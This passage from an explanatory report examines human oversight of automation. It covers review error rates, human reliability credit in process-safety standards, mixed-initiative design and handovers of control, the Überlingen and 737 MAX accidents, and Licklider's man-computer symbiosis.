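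Several recent papers address these practical problems. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites methods for working with experts who were not included in training, and for training when developers can consult only some of the experts on each case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) concerns experts whose performance changes over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) concerns experts with too many cases waiting. The AI contributes to this last problem, because each case it defers leaves the expert less time for the others.

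### Two independent judgements

In the designs so far, the radiologist usually sees the tool's answer before she gives hers. The hospital could instead have her read every scan without seeing that answer. If the two answers match, the result stands, and if they differ, a second radiologist decides.

Suppose the tool is wrong on 2 per cent of scans, the first radiologist is wrong on 3 per cent when she reads alone, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 scans, both would be wrong on 6 and they would disagree on another 488. If the second radiologist gets a tenth of those 488 wrong, the hospital ends up with about 55 errors.

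But some scans are hard for everyone. If the first radiologist is wrong on 30 per cent of the scans that the tool gets wrong, both are wrong on 60 scans in 10,000, ten times as many as before. The total number of errors rises to about 98. That is still fewer than the 158 left when she approved every draft, even though she catches the same 70 per cent of the tool's errors, because her own mistakes now usually cause a disagreement, which gives the second radiologist a chance to correct them.

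This pipeline requires a full reading of every scan and a second one for about 380 in 10,000. In most of the remaining errors, both readings agree on the wrong answer. These are the worst kind of error because the agreement looks like strong confirmation.

### Checking a sample

Checking a random sample corrects few errors. If the radiologist reviewed 5 per cent of the 9,000 confident results, she would see 450 scans containing four or five of the 90 errors, and would catch about three. The purpose of sampling is to find out whether the error rate is what the hospital thinks it is, especially among results that nobody otherwise reviews.

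Her mistakes distort this estimate too. If the confident results have a true error rate of 1 per cent, she would correctly object to 0.7 per cent of them and wrongly object to 0.99 per cent. The audit's estimated error rate would be 1.69 per cent, and more than half of that would come from her own mistakes. The hospital therefore needs a more reliable way to check her objections, such as a panel or a later scan.

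Sampling is also poor at finding rare faults. If one result in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, the hospital would need to check about 30,000 results to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these errors. If the reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors, the hospital would need to check about 43,000 to have the same chance of catching one.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The calculations above hold the reviewer's catch rate *d* at 70 per cent. In practice *d* depends on the tool, and it may fall as the tool improves. Suppose half of the tool's errors are obvious, and the radiologist catches 95 per cent of them. The other half are on scans that are hard for both her and the tool, and she catches 45 per cent of those, so her average is 70 per cent. The developer then releases a new version without the obvious errors, which cuts the tool's error rate from 2 to 1 per cent. Because only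 the hard errors are left, *d* falls to 45 per cent. The error rate after review falls only from 1.58 to 1.54 per cent, because the radiologist was already catching nearly all of the errors that the developer removed.

Rare faults also lower *d* because reviewers learn that their doubts are usually unfounded. A reviewer who checks 200 outputs a shift, of which one in 1,000 is wrong, meets an error about once every five shifts. If she catches seven of the ten errors in 10,000 outputs and objects to 1 per cent of the correct outputs, she will also raise about 100 mistaken objections. If she responds by objecting less, both *f* and *d* fall.

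The time available for each case also limits how well the check works. If the hospital produces 1,200 scans a day and a careful review takes three minutes, it needs ten radiologists reviewing for six hours each. If it assigns five, each scan gets 90 seconds. Sending reviewers only the tenth of scans with the lowest model confidence would cut the load to 120 scans, or six hours for one person. But those scans are harder than average, and if each takes six minutes, the hospital needs two people.

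If cases arrive unevenly, a reviewer needs more capacity than the average load requires. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average time from a case's arrival to her decision is *t*/(1 − *u*), where *t* is the average review time and *u* is the share of her time that is busy. With three-minute reviews, a case takes six minutes on average if she is busy half the time and 30 minutes if she is busy 90 per cent of the time. At the higher load, about four cases in five would take longer than the six minutes the controller had to separate the two converging airliners. Idle time keeps the queue short, though a manager who sees a reviewer idle for half her shift may mistake it for spare capacity.

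Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, find related problems across medicine, defence, journalism and other fields. Frequent or redundant warnings make staff less responsive to the important ones. Fluent, confident outputs encourage automation bias, as do detailed explanations that overload people who are already busy. The paper brings together other researchers' findings and does not estimate how much each problem lowers the catch rate. An organisation can work on all these problems through design and training, but it still needs to measure its reviewers' current catch rate.

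### How much credit safety engineers give a person

Engineers in chemical plants and oil refineries have had to estimate for decades how likely a person is to fail at a particular task, because many of their safeguards rely on an operator who hears an alarm and acts. They use human reliability assessment, in which an analyst breaks the task into steps and looks for ways each could go wrong. One common method, HEART, starts with a typical error probability for that kind of task and raises it for conditions such as time pressure or inexperience. For example, a starting probability of 0.003 becomes 0.03 if time pressure multiplies it by five and inexperience doubles it.

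The results depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, reports that companies borrowed data from situations that did not match, made optimistic claims about their operators and rarely analysed the task properly. They often counted only whether the operator would detect the problem, although the operator also has to decide what to do and then do it. Chambers worked at the laboratory of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

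HSE therefore uses cautious round numbers. According to its *Control systems*, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, with continuing checks on all of them, might reduce the failure rate to one in a hundred, but no lower.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in these industries, sets the same limit in its 2003 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces. A company that counts the plant's ordinary control system as a layer of protection must claim a risk reduction factor below 10 for it, unless the system meets the standard's stricter requirements for safety equipment. This means the company may not assume that the system stops more than nine in ten dangerous events.

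HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* applies this limit to people. An alarm and the operator's response to it can count as a low-integrity safeguard if the company claims that they reduce risk by a factor of no more than 10. If it claims more, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve must together meet IEC 61511's requirements for a safety system. *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, uses the same threshold.

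The 2016 edition of the standard also lets a company count at most two such layers from the ordinary control system, for a total risk reduction factor of 100, according to Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*. O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511* explains that the company can count only one if a failure of that system starts the dangerous event.

An annex to the 2003 edition, which the British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3* (2003) reprints, shows how engineers use these figures. A chemical reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years, and the rising pressure could rupture a column and start a fire. The engineers multiply 0.1 a year by the probability that each safeguard fails:

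| Safeguard | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Controls on electrical equipment that could ignite the vapour | 0.1 |
| Automatic control that shuts off the steam | 0.1 |
| Operator who hears a low-water alarm and shuts off the steam | 0.1 |
| Restricted access, so that nobody is nearby | 0.1 |
| Pressure relief valve | 0.01 |

The result is one event in ten million years. The operator reduces the expected frequency by a factor of 10, and the engineers allow even this only because someone is always in the control room and the alarm does not share a controller with the automatic steam control. The annex also gives a failure probability of 0.5 to 1.0 for people under stress. At 1.0, the operator would not reduce the risk, and the fire would be ten times as likely.

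Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Chambers lists cases in which HSE would give an operator no credit in such a calculation, such as when she relies on the control system's own sensor and display, or when she has other demands on her time. Many people who review AI outputs would fail both tests, because they see data that the AI has selected and review its outputs between other duties.

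A reviewer's task is also harder in one respect than answering an alarm, because a wrong AI output usually looks like all the others and she has to find the problem herself. An alarm alerts the operator to the problem, and HSE advises that the operator should have a "simple, obvious and invariant" written response to a safety-related alarm. The factor of 10 therefore seems a generous upper limit for a reviewer unless tests show otherwise, since it would require her to catch 90 per cent of dangerous errors. The radiologist who catches 70 per cent provides a factor of about 3.3, before counting the correct results she wrongly changes.

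When a factor of 10 is not enough, engineers add a safeguard that does not depend on the same person. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London and caused a huge explosion. Chambers explains that before the accident, companies relied on operators both to control the flow into tanks and to notice when something was wrong. Afterwards operators kept both jobs, but companies added an electromechanical device as the last layer of protection.

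## How do people and AI share initiative and control?

Designers of a review pipeline fix in advance when the person acts. In mixed-initiative work, control can shift between the person and the AI during the task, so designers have to decide when the system may step in, how control passes between them, and whose command takes priority if they disagree.

### From conversation to shared tasks

Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, date the first known use of "mixed-initiative" to 1970, when Carbonell applied it to a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. Linguists later studied how people share initiative with each other. Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, tracked who controlled the conversation through 1,862 turns of dialogue. They found that control passed between speakers quite differently when they were working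 on a task together than when one was advising the other.

*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (Chu-Carroll and Brown, 1997) distinguishes dialogue initiative, the lead in what the speakers are discussing, from task initiative, the lead in developing the plan. When a conflict alert makes an air traffic controller look at two aircraft, it takes the dialogue initiative but leaves the task initiative with her.

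By the late 1990s researchers were applying mixed initiative to planning and other shared work. The introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Allen, Horvitz and colleagues) describes a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best at the most suitable time. Jiang and Arkin add a stricter condition, that each side must have the authority to seize the initiative from the other. Many robots labelled mixed-initiative don't meet this condition because only the human operator can take over. The label is used just as loosely in data analysis. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 systems that their developers called mixed-initiative and found that 20 only offered the user a few options.

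### Act, ask or stay silent

A system that can take the initiative needs a rule for when to do so. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed one based on expected value. His test case at Microsoft was LookOut, an email add-on. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then opened her calendar with a draft appointment, asked whether she wanted help, or did nothing.

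Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help. There are four possible outcomes, since the system may act or not and she may want help or not. Each has a utility, a number for how good it is for her. Let *B* be the gain from acting instead of staying silent when she wants help, and *C* the loss from acting instead of staying silent when she doesn't. Acting is better on average when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

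Suppose a wanted action has a utility of 1, a missed need 0, an unwanted action 0.6 and correct silence 1. Then *B* is 1 and *C* is 0.4, so the system should act when *p* is above 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29.

The system can also ask whether she wants help before acting. If asking has a utility of 0.9 either way, the expected utilities are 1 − *p* for silence, 0.9 for asking and 0.6 + 0.4*p* for acting. Silence is best when *p* is below 0.1, asking from 0.1 to 0.75, and acting above 0.75.

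| Probability that she wants help | Stay silent | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.62 | Stay silent |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.96 | Act |

Asking is the best option across most of the range because a question disturbs her little here. If she is so busy that the utility of a question falls below about 0.71, the system should never ask, because either acting or staying silent is better at every probability. Horvitz notes that the other utilities also change with circumstances. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is then worse, and falls when she is in a hurry, because a missed need is then worse.

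In high-reliability work, the benefit of being right and the harm of being wrong differ greatly, so the thresholds move towards 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose that for the air traffic controller's separation tool, a warning about a real conflict does 99 times as much good as a false warning does harm. The tool should then warn her whenever the probability of a conflict is above 1 per cent, even though 99 in 100 warnings at that threshold would be false. Suppose the tool can also send a pilot a fuel-saving shortcut without asking her, and a bad shortcut would do 99 times as much harm as a good one does good. It should send one only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that the shortcut is good.

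The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. If the tool reports 99 per cent for shortcuts that are suitable 95 per cent of the time, each one it sends does an average of four units of net harm, counting a good shortcut as one unit of benefit. Horvitz's team started LookOut with about 1,000 example messages, and it could keep learning each time the user opened her calendar. A separation tool would have far fewer real conflicts to learn from.

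The timing of an offer of help also matters. Horvitz found that people reading long messages wanted more time before LookOut offered help, so the program waited longer. If a user ignored its question, it withdrew the offer. An air traffic controller's tool cannot withdraw a question as harmlessly, because the aircraft keep converging. Its designers must choose whether a proposed clearance waits for the controller's answer (level 5 on the levels-of-automation scale) or goes out without it (level 6).

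### Planning a day on Mars

Horvitz's rule covers when a system should offer help, but not how much of the task it should take on at once. NASA's experience with its Mars rovers suggests the amount matters just as much as the timing. Spirit and Opportunity landed in January 2004, and every day staff on Earth had to plan each rover's activities for the next day. They had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose scientific goals, build a plan, and turn it into commands. Scientists requested more observations than a rover could carry out, so that none of its capacity would be wasted. The plan had to fit the available energy and follow safety rules, such as a ban on moving the robotic arm while driving.

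A staff member called the Tactical Activity Planner built the plan with MAPGEN, a program that combined an existing plan editor with an automated planner. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues, describes three ways of using the program. The "plan everything" command built a whole plan from the list of requests. A second command fitted a few selected observations into the current plan, and a third placed a single activity as close as possible to a time the staff member had chosen.

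"Plan everything" did well by its own measure, producing plans with close to the largest possible number of observations, but staff rarely used it. Planners had to defend each plan to scientists and engineers at an approval meeting, and they could not explain the automatic plans because these had no intuitive structure. The plans also missed preferences that nobody had been able to encode. For example, scientists could specify that three pictures of the atmosphere must be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but not that they wanted the widest spacing possible.

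Planners instead added a few observations at a time. The resulting plan was often similar to the automatic one, but they understood it because they had adjusted it as it grew. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which was useful when time ran short. A radiologist who checks an AI's finished conclusion has to work out afterwards whether it makes sense, whereas the rover planners made or saw each main choice as they built the plan.

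MAPGEN still did a lot in the background. If a planner dragged an activity to a new time, the software kept it within the permitted range and moved other activities if necessary, changing the existing plan as little as it could. If an activity was too hard to fit in, the software dropped it so that the planner was not left waiting. How hard the software tried first depended on the activity's priority.

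MAPGEN's clearest weakness was its explanations. When an activity would not fit, it could list a minimal set of rules and earlier choices that conflicted with the activity, but during planning this list could contain hundreds of items. Only the developers used the lists as explanations, and they did so to find bugs. Bresina and colleagues later found ways to shorten the lists about tenfold, but dozens of items could still remain. Planners also wanted to break a rule temporarily while rearranging activities, or to freeze part of a plan, and the software did not let them.

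MAPGEN only partly meets Jiang and Arkin's definition of mixed initiative. It could block or shift an activity, but it never prompted the planner for help, and it built plans only on request. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that staff were still using MAPGEN more than two years into the mission and that it influenced the planning system for NASA's next Mars rover. SpaceNews reported that mission staff estimated MAPGEN had increased the scientific return by 20 to 40 per cent, for a development cost of $3.25 million. The percentage is their judgement rather than a measured effect, since no similar rover operated without MAPGEN.

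### Who should shift control?

The rover planners decided how much to delegate. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual terms. The system changes who does what in adaptive automation, while the person does so in adaptable automation. In a hybrid, either can make changes within agreed limits, which makes it the closest of these to mixed initiative.

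An overloaded controller may be too busy to notice that she needs help, let alone arrange it, so a system that steps in by itself could be valuable. But if she changes the level of automation herself, she knows that it has changed and who is now responsible for each aircraft. Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, favors leaving the choice to the person.

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested both systems with students doing several pilot-like tasks at once. The first experiment measured the brain waves of 40 students. For half of them, a computer estimated their engagement from these signals and used the estimate to switch one task, keeping a moving target centred, between manual and automatic control. Each of the other students got the same sequence of switches as a partner in the first group,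 regardless of their own brain waves. Matching the switches to the student's own brain waves made no significant difference to performance.

In the second experiment, half the students could press a button for ten seconds of automation, and their partners got the same help at the same moments without asking. The students with the button did worse than their partners on another of the tasks, and they reported a higher workload than both their partners and the students whose brain waves had controlled the switching. The abstract of the published version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, adds that the brain-based group had better awareness of the gauges. However, pressing a button for only ten seconds of help is almost a task in itself, whereas a controller who hands over a flight for its whole journey across her sector makes that decision once.

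More recent evidence from trained pilots supports giving the person a choice. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do a similar set of computer tasks while software estimated their workload. In some sessions the automation took over a task only if the pilot agreed, and in others it took over without the pilot's agreement. When pilots had agreed to the handover, they understood the situation much better, relied on the automation more appropriately, and spent less time checking on the task they had handed over.

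The two results are compatible because Bailey's students had to judge for themselves when they needed help, whereas the Army software monitored the pilots' workload and left the decision to them. The Army software's approach is the "ask" option in Horvitz's scheme, and it seems to keep much of the benefit of both approaches.

Vogl and colleagues also compared displays that explained what the automation was doing, and why, with displays that did not. Explanations increased workload, though the researchers had expected them to reduce it, and pilots understood the situation better without them. This looks like the opposite of the lesson from MAPGEN, where the main complaint was the lack of explanations. Time probably accounts for the difference, since a rover planner had hours to prepare for a meeting where colleagues would question her, while the pilots had several tasks to do at once. Vogl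 and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand or only in certain phases of a flight.

Experiments in simulated air traffic control show benefits from adaptive automation, but also some resistance. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* describes a system that began suggesting solutions once controllers had made too many decisions that complicated their own traffic. Safety and efficiency improved compared with fully manual control. But participants who got more of this support were more frustrated and less willing to accept it, perhaps because it implied that their decisions had been poor. The review *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* cites studies in which controllers performed better when brain signals triggered the assistance. Results for adaptable automation were more modest. Aviation Today's *How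 Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) reports that it did not harm controllers' performance or raise their workload.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 experiments across several industries. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, flexible automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety-related measures by about 0.30, and it reduced workload by about 0.50. The benefits were largest when the automation responded to the person's state, and smallest and least consistent when it responded to a drop in their performance. These results do not show whether the person or the system should shift control, because Johnson counted both user-initiated and system-initiated switching as adaptive. The safety measures were stand-ins such as situation awareness and recovery from failures, since the experiments could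 seldom measure accidents.

CODA, a European project described by Veyrié and colleagues, combines several of these ideas in a digital assistant for air traffic controllers. The assistant has three modes. In the manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm it. In the most active mode, it starts the action and lets the controller veto it. It chooses a mode based on the traffic, the number of tasks and signs of the controller's mental state, both now and in the near future. The designers limited it to non-critical support tasks. The controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart in every mode, so a badly timed switch should never leave two aircraft with nobody separating them. Veyrié and colleagues explain how they designed the assistant with controllers but don't report how well it performs.

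### Enough time to hand over

Whoever starts a handover, it works only if the person has time to take over. She has to notice the request, understand the situation, choose an action and carry it out, and the action then needs time to take effect. The handover is safe only if

time available > time to notice + understand + decide + act + take effect

Suppose the separation tool can no longer solve a conflict and returns the two aircraft to the controller. She takes 5 seconds to notice, 40 to understand the traffic and 20 to choose a solution. Giving the instruction and hearing the pilot repeat it takes 15 seconds, and the pilot needs another 10 to start descending. Descending 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute takes 40 seconds, which brings the total to 130 seconds.

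If the tool hands the problem to her six minutes before the aircraft would come too close, she has nearly four minutes to spare. If it first spends four minutes trying other solutions, she has only two minutes left and will be about ten seconds late. A tool that tries more solutions before handing over can therefore be more dangerous than one that hands over early.

The system also needs to allow for handovers that take longer than average, as about half do. If total handover time averages 130 seconds with a standard deviation of 30, and the times follow a bell curve, the controller needs about 200 seconds to finish 99 out of 100 handovers in time. If the system cannot guarantee her that much time, it needs a safe action it can take without her.

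The time she needs also depends on how much of the work the automation was doing beforehand. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had people detect conflicts in simulated air traffic with the help of automation that sometimes failed. Participants resolved the conflicts it missed faster when it had been doing less of the work. Automation that does more of the work should therefore hand back control earlier.

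This makes one form of adaptive automation look risky. *Adaptive automation*, a paper on distracted driving, gives the example of a system that detects that the driver is inattentive and returns some or all control to re-engage her. An inattentive driver needs the most time to take over, so this could be safe only when the road ahead leaves plenty of time.

### Blending two commands

Instead of passing control back and forth, person and machine can both steer at once. A common way to do this is to take a weighted average of their commands:

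*u* = *αu*_machine + (1 − *α*)*u*_human

Here *u* is the command that reaches the vehicle or robot, and *α* is the machine's share of authority, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the machine does). For example, if *α* is 0.5 and the driver steers 4 degrees to the right while the machine steers 2, the wheels turn 3 degrees to the right. Blending avoids an abrupt handover and can smooth out a shaky hand or a slight misjudgement.

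Averaging the driver's and the machine's commands works badly when the two have different plans. If there is a rock in the road, the driver might steer 10 degrees left to avoid it while the machine steers 10 degrees right. Either command alone would be safe, but with equal weights (*α* = 0.5) they average to zero and the car drives into the rock. Averaging two safe commands is reliably safe only if every command between them is also safe. Otherwise, the system has to choose one of the two.

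The person's ability to overrule the machine also shrinks faster than the formula might suggest. To get the result *u* she wants, she must command (*u* − *αu*_machine)/(1 − *α*). Suppose she wants the wheels to turn 2 degrees right while the machine steers 2 degrees left. She has to steer 6 degrees right if *α* is 0.5, and 18 degrees right if it is 0.8. If *α* is high enough, she has to steer further than the controls allow, although she still nominally shares control. If the system also varies *α* as its confidence changes, the same hand movement will have different effects at different times, and she may find it hard to tell the machine's mistakes from her own.

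### Who prevails in a disagreement?

When a person and a machine give opposite instructions, whoever receives them has to know which to follow. Two sets of air accidents show that neither always following the person nor always following the machine is safe.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the 2004 report by the BFU, the German accident investigator, a single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Both aircraft had collision avoidance systems, which coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. A few seconds after the controller's instruction, these systems instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew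 to descend.

The Boeing's pilots followed their system's instruction. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out their system's instruction to climb, but the controller repeated his own instruction and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. The controller's screen had not shown him the cockpit systems' instructions.

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followthe collision avoidance system while the Tupolev's crew followed the air traffic controller. Either source of instructions could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had treated it as final. If both had followed the system, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If the Boeing's crew had ignored the system and stayed level, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below.

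The BFU counted this confusion among the causes. International rules on the system were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operating manual gave more weight to the controller's instructions than to the system's. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the system's instruction to climb.

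Pilots must now follow the collision avoidance system even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This rule makes sense because the system tracks the other aircraft about once a second and coordinates the manoeuvres of both. It also takes priority only in the last moments before a possible collision, leaving the controller in charge the rest of the time.

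On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, software called MCAS kept overriding the pilots when it was wrong. Boeing had added MCAS to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was dangerously high, but it relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, that sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. According to the 2019 report by Indonesia's accident investigator, the KNKT, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about eleven minutes of flight. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

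MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with switches on their control columns, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. If they reversed only part of the tilt, each cycle left the aircraft more inclined to dive. They could also pull back on the column to move the elevators, smaller surfaces behind the stabiliser. As in blended control, the two effects added together, and the further the stabiliser tilted, the less the column could counteract it.

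The pilots did have the final say in principle, because two other switches cut off power to the stabiliser motor. The day before, another crew on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had used them and landed safely. But the flight manuals did not describe MCAS, so the crew of flight 610 had to work out what was wrong while a stall warning shook the captain's column and their instruments disagreed. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to the stabiliser movement without simulating the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. The time budget for taking over was therefore based on an easier problem than the one the crew faced.

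On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. This crew did cut off the motor, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed the software in their 2022 final report and described the situation as unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had caused the dive, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures and that the report said too little about the crew's actions. Even if the NTSB is right, Boeing had made safety depend on pilots quickly overruling a system they knew little about.

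Boeing's revised software, which the US aviation regulator approved in November 2020, compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree. Each time the sensors show that the nose is too high, the software pushes it down only once. It also limits how far it tilts the stabiliser, so the pilots can always counteract it by pulling back on the column.

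## What would make a person and an AI a symbiotic team?

In symbiotic teaming, the person and the machine must adapt to each other. A person and a machine can pass control back and forth for years without doing so. The idea of a close partnership with a computer dates from 1960, but most of the detailed requirements for it come from later research on how people coordinate.

### Licklider's partnership

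*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) took the term "symbiosis" from biology. Only one kind of insect pollinates the fig tree, and the insect's larvae feed inside the tree's ovary, so neither species can do without the other. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together almost as closely. At the time, someone with a problem might spend a day with a programmer and then wait a week for less than a minute of calculation. Licklider pointed out that a general who planned a battle this way would lose it before reaching the second step of planning.

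In the partnership J. C. R. Licklider proposed, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the preparatory work, such as finding information, running simulations and plotting graphs. He based this division partly on a record of his own working hours in 1957, though he admitted that one person was a poor sample. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once took several hours to put the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then saw what he needed in seconds.

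Licklider contrasted symbiosis with "humanly extended machines", systems meant to be fully automatic in which people mainly did the jobs that had proved too hard to automate. By this standard, an air traffic controller who watches the separation tool and steps in only when it fails is an extension of the machine. In a symbiosis, Licklider expected people to fill gaps and handle very unlikely events too, but to lead the work the rest of the time.

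Licklider thought symbiosis was probably an interim stage, because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. Licklider said this left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though the 15 might be 10 or 500. If he was right, a partnership could turn into a humanly extended machine without anyone deciding it should. Each software improvement would take over a little more of the person's work, until the person did only what the software couldn't.

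Licklider wrote that the computer would have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. He did not treat person and computer as equals, although Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, describes his paper as a vision of "co-equal partnership". He also did not require the computer to adapt to its user over months.

### What later researchers require of a team

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from what people need when they do a job together. They must agree to work together, which includes warning the others before dropping out. They must be able to predict each other's actions and redirect each other when conditions change. They also need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that each can rely on the others to share.

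A shared display is not enough to give a team common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a display that everyone could see. The commander still called one of his staff, because the display didn't show whether that person had noticed the event. Similarly, automation often doesn't show people what it is doing. If ice builds up on one wing, an aircraft's automation may correct for the uneven lift without alerting the crew until the automation is close to its limit. The pilots, unaware of the developing problem, may then take over too late or unprepared.

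The National Academies add shared mental models, which are the team members' common understanding of the task and of how each of them is likely to behave. A controller with a good model of the separation tool knows which conflicts it will flag. The committee judged that people and AI together will outperform either alone only if the people can predict the AI's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time.

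All these requirements serve interdependence, which *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) divides into two kinds. Hard interdependence exists when one side cannot do its part without the other. Soft interdependence exists when one side could manage alone but does better with help, such as a warning or a progress report. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle the soft kind. The definition in *Who is Helping Whom?* counts only actions that make a partner's later action possible, so it would miss much soft interdependence. For example, a controller can issue a clearance without the tool's warning about a storm, so the warning would not count.

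Designers can support both kinds by making each side observable, predictable and directable. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had already named observability and directability as the two basic features. The controller must be able to see what the tool is doing and will do next, and to change it easily.

Mutual adaptation is the hardest requirement to combine with the others. Klein and colleagues warn that making a machine more adaptable may make it less predictable, and that people may be reluctant to adjust to a system that keeps adjusting to them. If the separation tool starts showing its suggestions later because a controller usually ignores the early ones, she may take the lack of an early suggestion to mean there is no conflict.

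Adaptation is also hard to measure. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) define "symbiotic cognition" as a person and an AI forming one unit in which each constrains the other. They suggest measuring it by how much one's decisions reveal about the other's over repeated interaction. But a controller who approves every draft without reading it would also score highly, since her decisions would match the AI's perfectly. They also suggest checking how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's proposals, which would help to expose unread approvals.

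### An interdependence analysis for the separation tool

Johnson and colleagues offer a method for turning these ideas into a design. The designer breaks the job into steps, lists what each step needs, and rates how well each party could do it and how much the other could help. The method uses four colours for the ratings, which the table below replaces with words.

In the example of the two airliners converging at 35,000 feet, suppose the tool receives radar data and flight plans but cannot process pilots' radio messages.

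| What the job needs | Controller does it | Help from the tool | Tool does it | Help from the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting both flight paths | Mostly reliable | More reliable | Mostly reliable | More reliable |
| Knowing what pilots have reported | Able | None | Unable | Essential |
| Choosing a clearance | Able | Faster | Mostly reliable | More reliable |
| Sending the clearance | Able | Faster | Able | None |
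| Checking that the aircraft descends | Mostly reliable | More reliable | Able | Faster |

The only hard interdependence in the table is in the second row. Suppose a pilot further ahead has just reported severe turbulence at 34,000 feet. The controller heard the report, but the tool did not receive it, so it drafts a descent to that height. If she can only reject the draft, the tool may produce the same one again. At 20 seconds a draft, three rounds would take one of her six minutes.

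The designer can work out from this row what the tool needs:

- **Observability:** the controller can mark 34,000 feet as unavailable, and her screen confirms that the tool has registered it.
- **Predictability:** every later draft respects the mark until she removes it.
- **Directability:** she can ask for another solution, such as a climb to 36,000 feet, or take over the flight herself.

The fourth row shows that the tool can send a clearance without her help, so if it still needs her approval, that is because a rule requires it. Given the second row, the rule is useful because her approval is the last point at which her knowledge of the turbulence can affect the outcome. A version that chose and sent clearances in one step would remove that point.

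Each remedy creates new work. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a blind person relies on a guide dog to get around obstacles, so the dog relies on the person for directions. Similarly, the controller now has to remember to mark unavailable heights, which she is most likely to forget when she is busy. The designer could add speech recognition so the tool picks up pilots' reports itself. That would change "unable" to "mostly reliable", but the designer would have to work through the table again, because the controller would need to see which reports the tool had missed.

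### What happened when people and machines worked as teams

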